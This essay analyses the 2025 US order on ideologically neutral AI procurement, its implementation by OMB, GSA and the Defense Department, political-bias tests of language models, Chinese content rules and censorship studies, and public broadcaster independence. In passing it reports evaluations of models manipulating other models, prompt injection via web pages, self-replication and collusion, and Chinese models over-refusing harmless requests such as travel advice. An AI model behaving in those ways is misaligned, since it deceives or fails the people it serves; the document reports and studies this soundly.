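The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) names two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

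The neutrality principle also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. This restriction does not cover a slant that a model absorbed by accident from its training text, and a developer that openly states its model's outlook can at least argue that it complies.

Trump told the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as test results or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. Under the order, agencies should avoid asking for model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where practicable. The order does not let vendors meet the truth-seeking principle through disclosure,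 so publishing a system prompt does not excuse false answers.

The order's opening section sets out Trump's definition of DEI. Parts of it are uncontroversial, such as the objection to suppressing facts about race or sex. But the definition also covers the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The section gives three examples without naming the models. In one, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. This matches an episode in February 2024, when Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people and admitted that it had got them wrong.

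Trump limited the order to procurement and said the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the neutrality terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

### The budget office's memorandum

OMB had 120 days to turn the order into instructions and took 141, issuing Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on December 11. The memorandum's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI".

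Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, a document that summarizes training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency can ask vendors for more information if the planned use calls for it, for instance when the public will talk to the model. This can include system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the vendor's own bias tests. Vendors may also have to disclose training done abroad and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government, which would include adjustments for China's content rules as well as for European law.

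OMB told agencies to treat the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This may also expose vendors to liability under the False Claims Act, which can make a company owe three times the government's loss if it knowingly makes a false statement material to a government payment. Vendors therefore have reason to be careful about promising neutrality, which nobody has defined precisely.

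The memorandum does not bind national security systems, although OMB encouraged agencies to apply it to them where practicable. By law, these are mainly classified systems and those used for intelligence, military command or weapons, but not routine office software. The military can therefore buy a model for target analysis without the neutrality terms, but not one that drafts personnel letters. OMB also exempted work on general standards for testing AI, which covers the kind of work the government's testing center does.

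Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. They must also add the terms to existing contracts, where practicable, before extending them. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the order has no end date.

### What agencies and vendors have done

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through, tried to write one clause for all its AI purchases. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. The draft named DEI as an ideological dogma that AI systems may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The law firm warned that contractors might have to renegotiate their agreements with the companies that supply their models.

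In June GSA published a second draft for comment, which eased several other demands but tightened the one on neutrality. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model met the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure that it did, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The law firm pointed out that a contractor could be held responsible for a model whose developer did not even know it was supporting a federal contract. The draft capped liability, though, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected to parts of the draft, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

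On September 28, GSA conceded most of this and issued a final clause that replaces the neutrality rules with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the standard as substantially relaxed. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said the changes showed that the original requirement was technically and contractually unworkable.

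The clause keeps some of its original terms. The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend use of a model at any time. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that contractors must still hand over documents about the unbiased AI principles on request, although the clause no longer lists the principles. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that makes a model's answers more biased.

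The clause took effect on October 19, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts in an update scheduled for November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The clause is a deviation from GSA's regulations and serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule after another round of public comment.

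The day after GSA's softer clause took effect, the Defense Department took a stricter approach. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, who runs the department's contracting policy, sent buyers template contract language that keeps both principles and told them that compliance with the order is mandatory. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a possibly noncompliant answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Buyers may adapt the templates to each purchase. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller companies.

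| Document | What the vendor must do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Meet both principles | End the contract and charge decommissioning costs |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make commercial efforts to ensure that the model meets them | Suspend use until satisfied, and charge reasonable decommissioning costs |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Ensure that the model meets them | Suspend use until the vendor fixes the problem, within liability caps |
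| GSA final clause, September 2026 | Use reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity | Suspend use at any time, and charge decommissioning costs up to 25% of the affected order |
| Defense Department templates, October 2026 | Meet both principles, and answer notices within 15 business days | Enforce the principles as material contract terms |

The order has therefore produced two quite different standards within a month. A company selling to both the Defense Department and civilian agencies will probably prepare for the stricter one.

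### A pair of mirrored prompts

OMB's memorandum mentions one way of testing for bias, which is to compare a model's answers to pairs of political prompts. Suppose a tester gives a model these two requests in separate conversations:

1. "Write a short essay arguing that states should require voters to show photo ID."
2. "Write a short essay arguing that states should not require voters to show photo ID."

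In a hypothetical example, a model asked to argue for ID laws writes 250 words, with two arguments and a closing paragraph on what critics think. When asked to argue against them, it writes 400 words, with four arguments and no mention of the other side. Neither essay contains a false statement, so a reader might notice the bias only by comparing the two.

The pair of essays also shows where truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict. Supporters of ID laws often cite in-person voter impersonation, which studies have found to be very rare. Opponents often argue that the laws keep many eligible people from voting, but Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons (2021) found no significant negative effect on registration or turnout overall. An honest model should therefore qualify both essays. On a question where the evidence is more one-sided, such as whether vaccines cause autism, equally strong essays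 would be misleading. Someone has to decide which questions are open, and an official may want to make that decision when a government buys or funds the model.

Combining many pairs into one score can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a grader rates each essay for quality from 0 to 10 and subtracts the conservative essay's score from the progressive one's. If five of ten differences are +3 and five are −3, the average is zero, even though the model treated the two sides unequally every time. A tester needs the average difference to find a consistent tilt, and the average size of the differences regardless of sign, here 3, to find unequal treatment in either direction. A model that refuses all political requests scores zero on both measures, so the tester must also count refusals.

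### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used this method with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. An Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded whether the two replies were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides evenly in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. The companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

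Models scored much lower on acknowledging opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, in 46% of answers, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low score is not necessarily a fault, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want caveats. But a vendor could look neutral or one-sided depending on which of the three measures an agency picked.

Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it used its own model to grade its own models. To check for bias, it had GPT-5 grade the same answers, and the two graders agreed 92% of the time. Human raters agreed with one another only 85% of the time. Differences of two or three points between the leading models therefore probably mean little, though Llama 4's gap is too large for disagreement between graders to explain. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading method so that others could repeat the test.

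The headline percentage does not show the direction of the bias. A score of 94% leaves about 81 of the 1,350 pairs uneven, and these could all favour progressive positions or be split equally between the two sides. The difference would matter a great deal to an official enforcing the neutrality principle and to a company accused of breaking it.

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI staff wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrasing each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the tested model's own, covering only one side or dismissing the user's view. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged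 conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed any sign of political bias. The total includes replies about recipes, homework and computer code. A government chatbot that answers questions about immigration or benefits would get political questions far more often, so its rate of biased replies could be higher.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, independent researchers Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, although Republicans thought it was stronger. Raters saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. The study measures perceived slant, and an accurate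 answer can seem slanted to someone with a mistaken belief.

### The dispute over whose views count as bias

Supporters of the order can point to that study and to Google's images as evidence of a real problem. Any customer may refuse a product that gives bad answers, and the government has particular reason to, because a chatbot on an agency's website answers citizens' questions on the government's behalf. Companies remain free to sell whatever they like to other customers. The order also lets them comply partly by disclosing their models' instructions, which users of every political view might welcome.

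Critics reply that a neutral standard would not name only one side's ideas. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is DEI, which it defines to include ideas that researchers study and debate. Psychologists, for example, have measured unconscious bias for decades and disagree about how well the measurements predict behaviour. A truthful answer about unconscious bias would describe both the findings and the doubts, but it would also incorporate a concept that Trump listed as part of the problem. Vendors cannot tell from the order whether such an answer is acceptable.

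The vagueness gives officials a good deal of power even if they never cancel a contract. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" in GSA's clause could let officials label content ideological and refuse to work with its vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks an administration could still read the final clause broadly to push its agenda, though he sees much less room for this than in the drafts.

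The critics are right about the order's wording, but it has mattered less than they feared. OMB dropped the reference to DEI, and GSA's final clause requires little beyond what a careful developer would already want. The truth-seeking principle would be sensible under any president. The more lasting problem is that the order lets each administration decide what counts as dogma. A later president could keep the structure but replace "DEI" with "nationalism" or "climate denial", and today's supporters would have good reason to object. OMB could reduce this risk by defining bias through a published test, such as mirrored prompts, rather than a list of ideas. Officials could still influence the test by choosing the topics, but outsiders could check the results.

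### When the government is the only funder

GSA softened its clause after receiving more than 75 comments, many of them from companies that could stop selling to the government. A hypothetical company that earns $30 billion a year, including $600 million from federal contracts, would lose 2% of its revenue by refusing the neutrality terms. It could also sell the government an adjusted version and leave its main model unchanged. A publicly funded safety lab that refused would lose all its funding, and it might have only one model to adjust.

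OMB has already begun to address models that the government builds itself. An agency that develops its own language model must consider whether to apply the principles to it, and OMB expects the agency to document the model's training, testing and built-in controls. This requirement is mild, but a government lab's own superiors would decide how strictly to apply it, and the lab could not turn to a competitor's customers for support.

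A neutrality rule could also hinder safety research. Researchers might want to train a model with a hidden political slant to see whether standard tests can detect it. Such an experiment deliberately encodes partisan judgments that users cannot see, which the order forbids developers to do. A lab would need a written exception for research models, which the current memorandum does not clearly provide.

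The Constitution would protect the lab's answers only weakly, and the level of protection would depend on the lab's legal form. If the lab were a federal agency, its official statements would be the government's own speech, and the government may generally choose which views to express. Its researchers' personal rights would also offer little protection. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The Court left open whether this applies fully to academic research.

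A private nonprofit or university lab that depended on federal grants would have more protection, because the First Amendment limits the conditions the government can attach when it funds private speakers. The starting point is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a health department rule that barred staff in federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The majority reasoned that the government may fund one activity and not another, and that the clinics remained free to discuss abortion in separate programs paid for with other money.

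In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down, by six votes to two, Congress's requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that the requirement made groups profess a belief that also bound them outside the funded program. The government may thus define what its own program does but may not use the money to control what a recipient says elsewhere.

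This distinction would help a lab with several funders. The government could probably require a model built with its money to follow a neutrality rule, and a court could see that as defining the program. The government could not require the lab to declare its opposition to DEI in all its work, including research funded by a charity. If the government is a lab's only funder, the lab has no other work and no money of its own, so the *Open Society* ruling's protection for speech with its own money would not help it. A modest private endowment would help, since researchers can write a critical paper cheaply, but it would not pay for a second frontier model free of the condition.

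A lab that Congress set up to give independent findings could still challenge a political condition by citing *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on challenges to welfare laws by government-funded lawyers. The majority reasoned that the government had funded the lawyers to speak for their clients, and that the ban distorted the way lawyers normally work. The lab could claim that a political condition distorts research in the same way. That claim would be strongest if Congress had stated plainly in the founding law that the findings are the lab's own.

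Lower courts have applied related limits to Trump's orders. In September 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the National Endowment for the Arts could not disfavour applications for promoting "gender ideology", because a government running an open grant competition may not penalize applicants for their viewpoint. NPR and PBS made a similar argument against an order that cut off their federal money. However, a court might see a single lab, created to do a specified job, as closer to the clinics in *Rust* than to applicants in an open competition.

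A lab would also have to show that someone's speech is at stake. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. If other courts agree, a lab's published papers would have better protection than its model's answers. A lab that sued over a condition would depend on the government for its budget throughout the case.

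## State-backed AI labs and content rules in China

The American neutrality order applies only to models the government buys. China's rules apply to generative AI services offered to the public, and the most widely used ones need clearance before launch. China also has a state-backed lab that builds large models and tests them for many of the dangers a public safety lab would study, so one can ask whether control over what models say has spread to what researchers report.

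### Clearance before release

China regulates generative AI content through the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2023 with six other central bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security. The measures took effect on August 15 that year. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans, among other things, content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.

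Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the agency before release. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The measures exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so under this exemption a research lab can keep a model that breaks the content rules.

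Officials keep checking services after launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the agency made companies change their products. Baichuan, a Beijing model developer, stopped using data sources that officials considered questionable, and the security company 360 improved its software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The agency can fine companies or shut them down.

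### The question banks

Article 4 does not specify which answers are acceptable, but a national standard gives more detail. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups and specifies how many test questions companies should write for each.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
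|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property or trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical or financial answers | 20 |

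The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. It may not train on any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model must refuse, and the other contains questions it must answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes. The tester samples 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second, according to Tech Jack Solutions' summary of the standard. A company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question.

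The 90% rule constrains political answers only loosely, because it combines all the risks into one score. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 400 on the eight political and public order risks, and the tester samples all the risks in proportion. A model that gave unacceptable answers to half of those 400 and made no other mistakes would score 90% and pass. The refusal test and the agency's own audits probably constrain political answers more than this rule does.

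The standard is recommended and not legally binding, as ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* points out. Companies still have good reason to follow it, because its stated uses include the filing process. It also largely repeats a 2024 technical document that set the criteria for the Article 17 assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the 2025 text.

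### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, generally asking each question 100 times. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

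The difference in errors was smaller. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. DeepSeek's model gave such answers about 22% of the time, but Baichuan's and ChatGLM's rates were about 8%, within the foreign models' range of 6–10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

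The main rival explanation is training data. Decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on Chinese text may have little information about them even if its developer never restricted its answers. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models give more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu tested this explanation in two ways. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions.

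These checks make deliberate restriction more likely, but Pan and Xu caution that they do not prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the measures took effect, which fits the regulatory explanation, but its academic origins might explain its behaviour equally well. A recorded refusal can also come from a lack of knowledge, since *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counted some answers as refusals when the model had only said it did not know the politician in question.

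Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with the same political activities in China, in a foreign country and in an invented one. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the activity was in China, a pattern that general caution about politics would not produce. The models were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilize people than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilization was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research had found the same priority in Chinese social media censorship, which tolerated a good deal of criticism but suppressed collective action.

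The models also refused some criticism that had nothing to do with organizing people, which is more than this priority requires. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company risks punishment for allowing too much and loses little by blocking too much. For example, Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek's model refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. The standard's 5% limit on wrongful refusals is supposed to discourage this, but companies apparently fear giving an unacceptable answer more than exceeding the limit.

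Liu and colleagues, like Pan and Xu, could not separate the effect of regulation from that of training data and developers' other choices. But they found the China-specific pattern even in models that anyone can download, so when a public lab releases its models, its government's restrictions may also affect users abroad.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai city government has backed the Shanghai AI Laboratory since its launch in 2020. The split of its funding between the city, the central government and company partners does not seem to be public. Its founding director, the computer scientist Tang Xiao'ou, died in December 2023, and Bowen Zhou had succeeded him by the following summer. State research bodies in China normally have a Communist Party committee alongside the director, so Zhou is unlikely to have the final say on politically important decisions. The lab builds its own open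 models, InternLM, and has a center for safe and trustworthy AI, which makes it closer to a public safety lab than the American or British testing body is.

Shanghai AI Lab published its first large set of risk tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in July 2025. The tests covered 18 models, eight of them Chinese, in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. The lab sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, where red means developers should suspend development or deployment. No model reached red. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the lab could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical dangers. It also reported that newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

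In February 2026, a different group of researchers with similar names, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), published an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It reports new tests in five of the seven areas and names the models. The table shows the riskiest result from each side in three tests.

| Test | Riskiest Chinese model | Riskiest foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out cyberattacks (score from 0 to 1) | Qwen3-Max, 0.190 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.335 |
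| Changing another model's attitude | GLM-4.7, 97.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 98.8% |
| Manipulating another model's vote | Doubao Seed 1.8, 94.4% | Gemini 3 Pro, 92.7% |

The lab reports bad results about Chinese models by name. ByteDance's Doubao was the most successful at manipulating votes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the least, at 65.3%. In a test of malicious instructions hidden on web pages, 53% of the attacks initially succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The test had only 30 attacks and covered only Chinese open models. The researchers said practical constraints kept them from testing the best closed ones. The lab could easily have left this test out if it had wanted to protect Chinese companies.

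This evidence has two weaknesses. Neither report's list of evaluated models includes the lab's own InternLM, so the bad results it published concern other developers' products. The 2026 update is also inconsistent on cyberattacks. According to the text, no model got past up-to-date defences, but in the table of scores three models did, one of them Chinese. The inconsistency looks more like carelessness than political interference, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the scores.

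### Do the speech rules affect safety findings?

The published evidence suggests that the content rules and the lab's reports have stayed mostly separate. The rules cover what a public service tells its users, while the reports are research papers about a different set of dangers. Zhou co-wrote the 2026 update, so the lab's leadership presumably approved naming Chinese companies in it.

The government has also made these dangers an acceptable subject. The second version of its AI safety governance framework has more on catastrophic risks than the first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists loss of control, deception and self-replication among catastrophic risks. Its contributors include state media and telecom companies as well as foreign academics. But the report leaves out military AI, which it recognizes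 as an important part of AI safety, and explains the omission as a matter of research focus. A Chinese researcher can therefore probably report that a commercial model tries to copy itself without offending anyone in power. That freedom is weak evidence of what would happen to a finding that embarrassed the government or the army. None of the published findings is of that kind, which is also true of the British institute.

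Speech control may take developers' time away from safety work. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the standard uses it for political content as well as for privacy and discrimination. None of the 31 risks it lists is about loss of control, deception by the model, or help with biological weapons. A company preparing to file has to write at least 400 questions about core socialist values. The filing rules don't require any questions about whether the model would resist being shut down, though some companies may test for that anyway.

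The lab measures whether models can manipulate opinions, but none of its seven areas covers a government's use of models to shape what citizens know. Western developers' risk frameworks mostly leave this out too, so the omission is weak evidence that the lab was pressured. But raising the subject in China would be dangerous, so researchers there would not need to be told to avoid it.

### What outsiders cannot see

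Outsiders see only the findings that the lab publishes, so they cannot tell whether officials read the reports first, whether companies could ask for changes, or whether the lab has tested InternLM without publishing the results. The 2026 update left out new tests of biological and chemical dangers. The lab may have lacked time, thought the details too dangerous to publish, or been told to stop, and outsiders cannot tell which.

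Researchers elsewhere can check some of the published results, because many Chinese models are free to download. They could rerun the lab's tests on Qwen or GLM models and see whether its scores are too favorable. This check would be less reliable for closed models such as Doubao, because the company controls access and can change the product between tests. Rerunning the tests also would not uncover results that the lab never released.

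### Why the Chinese case says little about a democracy

China had an extensive censorship system long before it had chatbots, and the 2023 measures extended that system to cover them. A Chinese company that objects cannot rely on independent courts, an opposition party or a free press. American contractors, by contrast, complained publicly about the draft neutrality clause and got the government to drop most of it. The level of censorship in Chinese models is therefore a poor guide to how heavily a public lab's models would be censored in Britain or the United States.

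China is also a poor guide to some risks that democracies face. The same party has governed since 1949, so a lab there does not face the risk that an election will bring in officials who want to undo their predecessors' work. The American testing center lost its original mission that way. A lab in a one-party state might have steadier support, as long as it never defies the party.

Some of these mechanisms could also appear in a democracy, because they depend on incentives that companies and labs face anywhere. If officials punish a developer only for permitting too much, it will block too much. Publishing the test does not prevent political control. The Chinese standard is public, detailed and measurable, and officials still use it to enforce one party's politics. Preventing political control depends on who writes the list of risks and whether anyone can challenge it.

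## Public broadcasters and their editorial independence

For about a century, democracies have funded broadcasters that they promise not to control. Britain turned the BBC into a public corporation in 1927, and most other democracies now fund at least one national broadcaster. Editorial independence means that a broadcaster's staff, not government officials, decide what it reports. American, British and German laws protect this independence in different ways, and politicians in each country have found different ways around them.

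### Federal money without federal control

In 1967 the US Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private nonprofit that passed federal money to local stations and to the national networks, NPR for radio and PBS for television. Its founding act, published on govinfo, declared that CPB "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". A ban in the U.S. Code, *Federal interference or control* (2022), stopped federal agencies and officials from using the act to direct, supervise or control public broadcasting, CPB or the stations it funded. The main exception concerned equal opportunity in hiring.

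The Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 banned federal control of public broadcasting but left politicians in charge of the budget and board of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB). The president nominated its nine directors and the Senate confirmed them, with no more than five from one party. In 1972 Richard Nixon, whose aides complained of liberal bias in public television, vetoed a two-year funding bill.

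Congress responded in 1975 by funding CPB two years in advance. It approved the money for 2023, for example, during its work on the 2021 budget. CPB listed protection from "politically motivated interference with programming" among the reasons for this arrangement. A legislator angry about a program could not easily punish it in the current year's budget, and the anger might pass before the next open budget took effect. An early version of the plan would have put the appropriation into the 1975 act itself. The appropriations committees accepted the reasons for early funding but objected to including the appropriation in the act, so CPB still depended on Congress approving its money every year.

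### How Congress took the money back

On May 1, 2025, Donald Trump ordered the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) and all federal agencies to stop funding NPR and PBS. His order, *Ending Taxpayer Subsidization of Biased Media* (2025), argued that news outlets were few in 1967 but are plentiful now, and that government funding is "corrosive to the appearance of journalistic independence". People who care about a free press can take the argument about independence seriously, since a newsroom that needs the government's money has a reason to avoid offending it.

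The administration weakened its case by also objecting to particular stories. Trump's order claimed the networks' viewpoints did not matter, only their failure to be fair and accurate. The next day, the White House's *President Trump Finally Ends the Madness of NPR, PBS* (2025) accused them of spreading "radical, woke propaganda" and listed coverage it disliked, including an NPR story about an author who had eaten a human placenta.

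Congress then cancelled the money itself. The rescission law of July 24, 2025 took back $535 million for each of fiscal years 2026 and 2027, or $1.07 billion in total. It passed the House by 216 to 213 and the Senate by 51 to 48. An ordinary spending bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, but the Impoundment Control Act limits debate on a president's rescission request, so a simple majority is enough. Congress could therefore take CPB's money away with fewer votes than it would normally need to provide it. Advance funding had protected CPB against delays and vetoes, but not against a majority willing to cancel the funding.

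CPB let most of its staff go at the end of September 2025, according to Current's *CPB will dissolve following unanimous board vote* (2026). Its board then chose to dissolve the organization and announced the decision on January 5, 2026. CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026) reports that CPB's leaders thought a dormant body "could have become vulnerable to future political manipulation or misuse". A dormant CPB would have cost little to keep, though, and a later Congress might have funded it again.

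On March 31, 2026, Judge Randolph Moss ruled for the networks, finding that Trump's order violated the First Amendment, but the decision came too late for CPB. He wrote that the order "singles out two speakers" and bars them from all federally funded programs because of their speech, even if the money would pay for emergency broadcasts or children's television, according to MTPR's *Federal judge finds Trump violated free speech by ordering NPR defunded* (2026). Other agencies, including the National Endowment for the Arts and the Department of Education, had already cancelled grants under the order, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump's directive cutting off funding for NPR and PBS violates*.

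Moss's ruling does not affect the rescission, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump executive order targeting NPR, PBS is unconstitutional, judge rules*. Common Dreams' *Win for Public Media as Federal Judge Blocks Trump Assault on NPR* reports that Moss also accepted that the government may fund its own speech and choose among applicants on legitimate criteria. A president therefore may not punish two named networks for their coverage, but Congress may stop funding public broadcasting altogether, even if many members vote to do so because they dislike the coverage.

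The rescission was partly an act of democratic accountability, because Congress voted in public and voters could hold their representatives responsible in the 2026 elections. It also cut funding for hundreds of local stations that the president had not complained about. NPR and PBS survived because federal money had supplied only a small part of the system's revenue, generally put at around 15%, and because listeners and viewers donated more once Congress threatened to cut the federal money.

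### Voice of America's firewall

Voice of America (VOA) is more closely tied to the government. It began broadcasting abroad during the Second World War, and Congress funds it through a federal agency, the US Agency for Global Media. But it has stronger legal protection than CPB had. Michigan Public's *Voice of America staffers sue, alleging Kari Lake put on propaganda* (2026) describes the "firewall", a set of rules that is supposed to keep officials out of VOA's editorial decisions. VOA's staff traditionally presented official policy in clearly labelled editorials, separate from the news.

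In 2020, after officials in the first Trump administration had interfered with the leadership of the government-funded networks, Congress made the appointment or removal of the networks' directors subject to approval by an independent advisory board of seven. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he dismissed six of the board's members and did not replace them, according to ČT24's Czech-language report *Trumpova vláda propustila ředitele Hlasu Ameriky nelegálně, rozhodl soud*. Only Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who sits on the board because of his office, remained. The board could not vote without at least four more members.

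In March 2025 the agency placed 1,042 staff on leave and shut down most of VOA. Kari Lake, a former television presenter whom Trump had chosen to lead the changes, told VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, that his employment would end on August 31. He sued, relying on a rule, quoted in an August 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, that the director "may only be . . . removed" with the approval of a majority of the board.

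Abramowitz won in the district court and again on appeal. The appeals court ruled on November 10, 2026 that officials had no authority to remove him without the board's consent, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026). The Supreme Court had struck down the removal protection of trade commissioners less than five months earlier, but the broadcasting law requires a board's consent rather than proof of misconduct. Trump could still fill the board with supporters, but that would take time and Senate confirmation.

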